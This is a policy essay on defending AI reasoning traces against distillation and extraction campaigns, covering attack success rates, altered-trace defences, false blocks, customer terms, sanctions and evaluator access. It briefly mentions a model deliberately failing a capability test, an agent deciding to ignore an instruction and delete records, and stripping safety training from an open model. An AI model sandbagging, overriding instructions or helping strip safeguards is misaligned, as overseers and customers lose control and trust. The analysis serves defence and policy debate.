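The threshold of 10,000 transcripts may be too high. Li, Cao and colleagues raised a student model's average maths score by about 12 points with only 4,618 traces. A student model could learn a lot from a small, well-chosen leak that doesn't meet Anthropic's definition. Long agentic transcripts may be harder to learn from than maths solutions, but they contain more text.

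ai.rud.is mentions no reinforcement learning in these tests, so whether the protection would survive that further training is unknown. Anthropic itself described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

Anthropic published more specific scores in October. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The test has 500 tasks, so the 8.6-point difference is 43 tasks. By the same rough calculation as for OpenAI's cyber tests, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

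This result supports OpenAI's finding that a student learns more from full traces than from summaries, though the teacher and type of work were different. But fixing bugs is ordinary programming, so the result isn't direct evidence about restricted tasks. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so the total gain is unknown. It also doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

### Combining the two measurements

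The number of traces leaked is

traces leaked = attempts × success rate

The value of those traces is

uplift from the leak = score with leaked traces and summaries − score with summaries alone

Suppose a company trains student models on different numbers of its own traces. A student trained on 1,000 traces scores 2 points higher than one trained only on summaries, and a student trained on 100,000 traces scores 10 points higher. The table applies these invented numbers to three campaigns, then adds a case in which students already learn most of the skill from the summaries.

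| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Traces leaked | Uplift from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 10 points |
| Strong protection | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2 points |
| Strong protection, larger campaign | 20 million | 0.5% | 100,000 | 10 points |
| Weak protection, very informative summaries | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 1 point |

From the first case to the second, the success rate falls by 99% but the uplift falls by only 80%, because the student learns more per trace from the first thousand traces than from later ones. In the third case, making a hundred times as many attempts cancels out the better protection. In the fourth, half of all attempts succeed, but the leak adds little because the student could have learned nearly as much from text that the company gives away.

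The next table applies the same formula to OpenAI's success rates to show how many attempts it would take to reach the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition, if each successful attack produced one usable trace.

| Reasoning wanted | Attempts against GPT-6 Astra | Attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 18,500 | 5 million |
| From the current request | 43,700 | 1.1 million |

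An attacker would choose the easier target, so the new defences raise the minimum number of attempts 60-fold, from about 18,500 to 1.1 million. For earlier requests alone, the improvement is 270-fold. The estimate of 1.1 million would be too low if each attack took several requests or produced only part of a trace, and too high if the attacker found a method that worked much better than average.

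A very large campaign could still make 1.1 million extraction attempts. Alibaba's campaign against Claude produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. But the attempts would be hard to hide. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI sent about four requests per user over two days. At that rate, they would need about 280,000 accounts, compared with 4,600 against the original defences. Much of the benefit of a low success rate therefore comes from forcing attackers to send more traffic, which gives the company a better chance of finding the linked accounts.

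### Altered traces and students that adapt

A company can show an altered version of a model's reasoning that is less useful for training another model, rather than hiding the reasoning completely. Savani and colleagues alter the reasoning as the model generates it, using a method called antidistillation sampling. Other methods edit the finished text.

Rewriting a trace changes its form but keeps most of the information. For example, Ding and colleagues reordered traces, which cut one student model's score on a maths exam by 18 points. Anthropic's paraphrasing of connector text is a simpler kind of rewriting.

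Selective removal deletes the steps that matter most to a student model. In the earlier example, 473 × 86, a company could delete the line 473 × 6 = 2838 and leave the other row, 37840, and the answer, 40678. A person could recover the missing number with one subtraction, but a student model would have to learn to get from the question to the answer without that step, which is much harder.

In Lù and Reddy's web experiment, a student model trained on shortened reasoning performed worse than it had before training. The researchers cut the text at a fixed length rather than choosing important steps to remove, so the result shows only that incomplete reasoning can be bad training material.

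In a simple test of such a defence, the student trains on the altered text as is. A developer who got a poor result would probably try something else, such as cleaning up the text, leaving out the worst examples or training the student further. Basic clean-up alone helped in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Allouah and colleagues therefore want researchers to test defences against students that adapt.

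An invented example shows how much this can change the result. A student model scores 25% without the teacher's text, 40% after training on unaltered traces and 20% after training on altered ones. Against a developer who doesn't adapt, the defence removes the whole 15-point benefit and lowers the score by another 5 points. If a developer who adapts can raise the last score to 36%, the defence removes only 4 of the 15 points, or 27% of the benefit.

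OpenAI's automated attackers follow the same principle by changing their approach when an attempt fails. But they adapt only while trying to get the trace. The developer of a student model can also adapt after getting it, and an extraction test doesn't cover that stage.

Adaptation is a particular problem for rewriting because rewriting aims to keep the reasoning useful to people. If the information remains, another model may be able to convert it back into a form that suits a student model. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence that reveals enough to rebuild approximate traces is likely to fail. They suggest that batch-level defences, which work on many outputs together, could be more effective.

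### The cost to legitimate users

An extraction rate means little without the rate of false blocks, because a model that refused every request would never leak a trace. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's report gives no such figure. Readers therefore can't tell from OpenAI's extraction rates whether its models have become better at recognising attacks or are refusing more ordinary requests for explanations as well.

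A filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests can still block more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and the filter catches it. The filter would also block about ten of the other 9,999, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be legitimate. The true share depends on how common attacks are, but it matters more now that Anthropic charges for blocked requests.

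Tying traces to conversations affects many more developers, because software often edits conversations for harmless reasons. After hours on a bug, a programming agent may have too much text to keep sending back, so the developer's software replaces the early messages with a short summary. Other software shortens tool results, or changes the model's instructions or tools partway through. Any of these edits can break the link between a trace and the messages that produced it.

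With Claude, the edited request then fails unless the developer has chosen to let Anthropic drop the affected traces. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops them automatically. When traces are dropped, the model continues without its earlier reasoning and may have to repeat it, which takes more time and tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, answers can also get worse. Anthropic recommends dropping traces only as a temporary measure while developers update their software.

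Developers can avoid most of this by adding to a conversation without changing what is already there. Both companies offer ways to shorten conversations that grow too long, and OpenAI's method keeps the later reasoning usable. Anthropic also lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Conversations that stay unchanged can also be cheaper and faster, because Anthropic can reuse more of its earlier processing. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

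Blocking distillers also costs the companies money. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. Distillers are paying customers, so a company that ignores them earns more in the short term and doesn't have to pay for building defences.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding traces because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and because a trace is often the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Without it, a customer may discover the problem only after the agent has done something destructive. Most of OpenAI's new measures don't take away anything customers were allowed to see before, since OpenAI was already hiding the full traces. But Anthropic now paraphrases connector text, which customers could previously read in full and use to check what an agent was doing.

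## Which rules could protect traces, and what would each cost?

OpenAI forbids its customers to extract traces, but people who extract them on a large scale already use false accounts and ignore the terms. American officials and members of Congress have proposed sanctions on the companies behind this extraction, though nobody has publicly measured what those companies gained from traces. Some less burdensome measures need less proof to justify them. For example, companies can warn one another about attacks, and outside evaluators can read traces on a company's premises without taking them away.

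### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from trying to extract protected reasoning by getting around safeguards, reverse engineering or gaining unauthorised access. They also forbid using OpenAI's models or outputs to help train a model meant as an alternative to OpenAI's own. The second ban covers answers and summaries as well as traces, and it includes tasks such as grading or filtering training data. It also applies to people who collect the material for someone else and never train a model themselves.

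OpenAI now requires its approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that use a model for one of their features. The rule targets resellers, though it may not deter them much. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales, and that another reseller lists banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

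OpenAI has discouraged users from extracting reasoning traces since it released o1. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reports that in September 2024, users received warning emails after asking o1 certain questions. One user said that mentioning "reasoning trace" was enough to trigger a warning. The user may have exaggerated, but a filter that reacts to a phrase will flag curious customers as well as people trying to copy traces.

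A contract binds only the people who accept it. OpenAI could sue a customer who breaches the ban on model extraction in its *Business terms*, but someone who buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the resellers, some of which may be within a court's reach even when the Chinese developers are not.

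The terms also make independent research harder. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers need permission to study whether its traces leak or what they contain. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards.

### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation signed by Michael Kratsios. It imposes no penalties, though AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) made it sound severe. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

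Kratsios argued partly on safety grounds, writing that distillation lets foreign developers strip security protocols from the resulting models, according to a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Asia Times quotes his charge that these developers get past safeguards and expose "proprietary information", which could include traces. In June, President Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect the most advanced models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

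The most developed bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with the networks of false accounts they used. The government would publish a list of these entities and report to Congress every year for three years. Officials would have to decide whether to restrict trade with each entity, and the president could choose to freeze its assets.

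Just Security describes the assessment as especially valuable because the public record doesn't show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. The assessment would be useful for decisions about traces only if it separated their effect from the effects of answers, summaries and grading.

A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control access to American technology through cloud services and model APIs. A third, introduced in October, would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Each bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

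Pressure on the US government to act against distillation has grown. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that recommends sharing more threat information and penalizing illicit extraction. The same day, OpenAI called for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not restricted trade with any Chinese AI company over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

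### Warnings between companies

A campaign can look small to each company if it spreads its requests across several. If a developer queries the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each sees only part of the traffic. The Frontier Model Forum already helps its members share some warnings, but CNAS noted in June that xAI, the maker of Grok, wasn't a member.

Legal uncertainty limits what companies tell one another. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that company lawyers seemed to be advising caution. Another law restricts what a service may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the service's own property, but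 nobody has settled whether the exception covers sharing across the industry.

Toner, CNAS and Just Security call for guidance from the Justice Department. The department issued such guidance for cyber threats in 2014, when it and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns. Congress made that position law the following year.

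CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of prompts, which are short codes computed from the text. Two companies that receive the same prompt would get the same code, so they could recognise a campaign targeting them both without showing each other what a customer wrote. Attackers could avoid an exact match by rewording each prompt, so companies would also need to compare account details and traffic patterns.

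Sharing warnings between companies is one of the cheaper ways to protect traces, and the same warnings help against fraud and hacking, which is why Toner prefers it to measures aimed only at distillation. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the common collection methods also have harmless uses, such as asking a model to criticise a piece of reasoning. If one company flags a researcher by mistake, the researcher could lose access to several companies' models.

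### The options side by side

The table compares seven policies by their effect on the two routes to uplift. Companies could combine most of them.

| Policy | People who read traces | Developers who train on traces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide traces by default | See only what leaks | Still have answers and summaries | Customers lose a way to check the model |
| Guard traces as strictly as model weights | See even less | Still have answers and summaries | Researchers lose access too |
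| Match protection to measured uplift | See traces only in low-risk subjects | Get only traces that teach little restricted skill | Repeated testing |
| Give vetted users full access | Must pass checks first | Collect slowly if the company limits volume | Identity checks and excluded customers |
| Guarantee access for outside evaluators | No change for the public | Little change | Supervision and a small risk of leaks |
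| Sanctions and export controls | No effect | Foreign companies pay more or lose access | Burdens on American firms, and retaliation |
| Leave traces open | See everything | Get everything | Both routes to uplift stay open |

### The case for visible traces

O'Shei argues that customers have practical reasons to read the traces they pay for. Suppose an agent is tidying a database, and its trace shows that it has decided an instruction to keep old customer records no longer applies. A customer who reads this in time can stop the agent before it deletes anything. O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable, but they can still help customers prevent some accidents.

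Providers could answer this objection by having a second model read the hidden traces and alert customers when the agent seems to be ignoring an instruction. That would catch obvious problems, but a provider may not know that a particular folder matters or that a harmless-looking step breaks a customer's internal rule. Customers would also have to trust the provider to report its own model's mistakes.

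Open-weight models also weaken the case for hiding traces. Anyone who wants traces to read or train on can get them from an open-weight model, so hiding a closed model's traces protects only the closed model's advantage over open ones. If a company's model is no stronger than the best open-weight model, hiding its traces protects little except the company's business. Companies with the strongest models have a better argument, because their models still lead open-weight ones by several months in cyber skills.

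Several AI companies judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Wildeford and Bearman warn that if a rival copies a strong model and publishes the result without safeguards, the next American release adds less marginal risk, and its developer may feel free to relax its own protections. A company that opened its traces whenever rivals caught up could make it easier for them to catch up again.

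Hiding traces may also encourage customers to switch to Chinese open-weight models. The House committees found that American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American models in performance. Readable traces would give companies that regularly debug agents another reason to switch. The committees regard the growing dependence on Chinese models as a security risk, so a rule meant to protect American capabilities could add to that risk by leading some customers to switch.

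Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposes action against the Chinese companies. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes him saying "I would do nothing" and suggesting an American distillation regime. Such a regime would help competition by spreading advanced skills among more companies, but it would also produce more copies without the original's safeguards. Requiring each copy to have its own safeguards would help little if the developer then published the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing power.

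### Guarding traces like model weights

O'Shei worries that companies are starting to treat traces like weights, which they guard more closely than anything else they own. Both can help a rival reproduce a model's skills, but Toner points out that distillation can't steal a whole model. A thief who gets the weights can run the model immediately and modify it freely, while someone with traces still has to train another model and may recover only part of the original's skill.

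Traces are also harder to secure than model weights. Customers can use a model while its weights stay on the company's machines, but the model writes a new trace for almost every difficult request. Staff need to read traces to investigate failures and look for deception. If traces required the same permissions and physical security as weights, fewer staff would read them, and the company could miss warning signs.

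Strict protection makes more sense for large stored collections of traces than for single ones. A thief would gain little from one trace about a spreadsheet, but a million selected traces might form a training set. Such collections are a realistic target. According to Toner, hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and much of it could probably help train advanced models. A company could guard its archives as strictly as its model weights, while letting staff and approved outsiders read individual traces under lighter rules.

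### Protection that follows measured uplift

Toh and Jain propose narrowing access to an AI system as its capability and potential for harm increase. They discuss whole models, but a company could apply the same principle to traces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have safety frameworks in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger controls. For traces, the trigger would be how much the trace improves a student model's performance.

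The company should measure that gain on restricted tasks, even when the traces come from permitted work such as programming. The invented figures below show how the test could work.

| Traces shown to the student | Extra gain on a cyber test | Extra gain on a biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and contract law | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Mathematics | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Programming | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
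| Defensive security | 9.0 points | 0.2 points |

If the company protected every subject with a gain of 2 points or more on either test, it would hide the traces from programming and defensive security and show the rest. Before showing those, it would have to train one more student on all of them together, because small gains from several subjects could add up.

Testing would be expensive. Comparing traces with summaries in four subjects takes eight student models, or 24 if the company trains each one three times to allow for chance. The company would have to repeat the work for each new teacher model. It would also need strong students and plenty of reinforcement learning, since a weak test would make traces look safer than they are. Leading companies can afford this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already run similar comparisons, but a small developer might find it cheaper to hide everything.

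Tests on student models also can't measure what a person might learn by reading a trace. A trace that barely improves a student model could still contain one hazardous detail missing from the answer. So the company would need a separate filter for such passages, even in subjects where it otherwise shows the full trace.

### Full access for vetted users

Under this policy, a company would show full traces to customers who prove who they are and why they need them. Toh and Jain propose similar conditions for the most capable models, including recording use and being able to withdraw access. Wildeford and Bearman recommend lighter identity checks for API customers generally, especially those who send many requests. Banks also check customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

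A vetted customer could still sell the traces or lose them to a hacker, and the company can't recall text that someone has copied. But it can limit the damage by capping how many traces each account receives. With a cap of 50 full traces a day, one account would need 200 days to collect the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic uses as a threshold for a successful distillation attack. Someone debugging an agent may need only a few traces a day, so the cap would rarely affect them.

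The cap depends on vetting to catch false accounts. The reseller that Anthropic caught running more than 20,000 of them could collect a million traces a day under the same limit if its accounts passed the checks. A volume limit also doesn't prevent someone from getting a single dangerous trace, so the company would still need to restrict traces on hazardous subjects to people with a particular reason to see them, such as security teams testing their own software.

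Vetting would mainly burden customers who can't easily prove their identity or purpose. A large bank can fill in the forms, but an independent programmer or a student in a poorer country may not be able to. Toner warns that stricter controls on misuse are likely to flag legitimate activity too. Still, vetting would leave these customers no worse off than they are today, because the major American companies don't show them full traces now.

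### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have a stronger claim to see traces than most customers, because they have to judge a model's conduct on behalf of people who can't. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, its answers may not show whether it lacked the skill or failed deliberately because it recognised the test. The trace might show which, though an evaluator would need other evidence too.

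Toh and Jain would require controlled access for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, in their two more capable tiers. Toner argues that companies must not use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She describes how an independent auditor could work inside a company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. She was discussing disclosure in general, but the arrangement suits traces well, because an auditor could read hundreds of them and report what they show about the model without taking any copies away.

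Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Toner answers such concerns by arguing that sensitive information is already exposed to spies inside the company, so any added risk should be compared with that existing one. A few hundred traces would also make a poor training set, since even the small collections in the maths experiments held thousands. An auditor working on-site couldn't easily take any traces away.

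If evaluators need the company's permission to read traces, the company can pick sympathetic ones or exclude a critic after an unfavourable report. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving evaluators a right to access, with a public body approving them and setting minimum conditions, such as how many traces they may read and whether they may choose the tasks. The company could still remove private customer data and object to publishing particular passages.

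### Sanctions and export controls

CNAS, Just Security and Wildeford and Bearman all favour penalties on foreign companies that extract capabilities. They argue that distillation is cheap and the companies that do it face few consequences, so better defences alone won't stop them. These penalties could only deter foreign companies from training on traces. They can't prevent a criminal from reading a leaked trace or an American company from copying capabilities.

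The first step most of them propose is the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. But CNAS explains that the department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as something it controls. The House committees note that Zhipu, for example, is on the list, and Zhou's account implies that this was not over distillation. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu still ran a large campaign against Claude in the summer of 2026. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap in the controls.

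CNAS also wants an emergency order that would bar American companies from selling model access to named foreign developers. The government would first freeze resellers' assets, then the developers' if they continued. Wildeford and Bearman prefer a trade-secret theft law that the government first used in February 2026. They acknowledge that treating skills copied through a model's outputs as a trade secret would be a new legal interpretation.

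Controls on chips could have a wider effect. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that NSTM-4 needs a companion policy on access to advanced chips. Limiting chips would leave a company that copies models with less computing power for reinforcement learning, so it could do less with traces, summaries and answers. But it would slow all of the company's AI work, including work that involves no copying.

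In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) warns that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls have to apply before then. If a Chinese company has already trained a model on stolen traces and released it, sanctions can punish the company but can't withdraw the model.

These measures would affect far more than the accused companies. Cloud services would have to screen customers, and freezing a developer's assets could disrupt payments and hosting for American firms that had built products on its models. China has warned of countermeasures, according to Martindale. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, considers the threat real but wants a carefully calibrated response because of these wider effects.

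Toner makes the most serious objection, which is that nobody knows how much distillation matters or how well companies can defend against it, so a measure aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. It might, for instance, take investigators away from Chinese cyberattacks. Wildeford and Bearman accept that the amount of skill transferred is "unclear and disputed", but think that detecting attacks without punishing them invites more. Just Security answers that H.R. 8283 allows sanctions without requiring them, so the president could threaten a company with them and hold back if it stopped.

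That flexibility is a good reason to do the assessment first, because a penalty as severe as freezing a company's assets should depend on what the company gained as well as what it collected.

### Do safety arguments serve commercial interests?

In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of a double standard for calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs.

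The charge is strong against arguments based on ownership. Writers whose books a company used to train a model without their permission may reasonably wonder why the model's outputs deserve more protection than their own work. The charge is weaker against arguments based on safety, because a copied model could write exploits for criminals regardless of who had a right to the text.

The safety argument applies to copies made anywhere, but CNAS defines adversarial distillation as copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under its authority, and H.R. 8283 also covers only organisations linked to particular countries. If a developer in California used stolen traces to train a model without safeguards and then published it, the model would be just as useful to a criminal as one from Beijing. The Frontier Model Forum's definition fits the safety argument better because it covers malicious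 actors of any nationality.

OpenAI's terms have a similar inconsistency, because the rule on training depends more on whether a new model competes with OpenAI's than on whether it is dangerous. The company introduces its rules on training by saying that a copy can gain a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but it forbids training only when the new model is meant to replace one of its own. A firm that used harmless answers to train a competing customer-service assistant would break this rule. A laboratory that trained a specialised biology model might not, if the model didn't compete with OpenAI's, although the rules on weapons and on extracting traces would still apply.

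The danger could still be real. A drug company profits when regulators keep untested copies of its medicine off the market, but those copies can still poison people. Likewise, OpenAI's finding that full traces passed on more cyber skill than summaries could be right or wrong regardless of who benefits from it.

The commercial motive affects how much outside checking the claims need. Evaluators with on-site access could repeat the comparison using OpenAI's real traces and students they chose themselves. OpenAI could also commit in advance to showing traces in any subject where the extra gain proved negligible. It would then need a reason other than uplift to hide them there.
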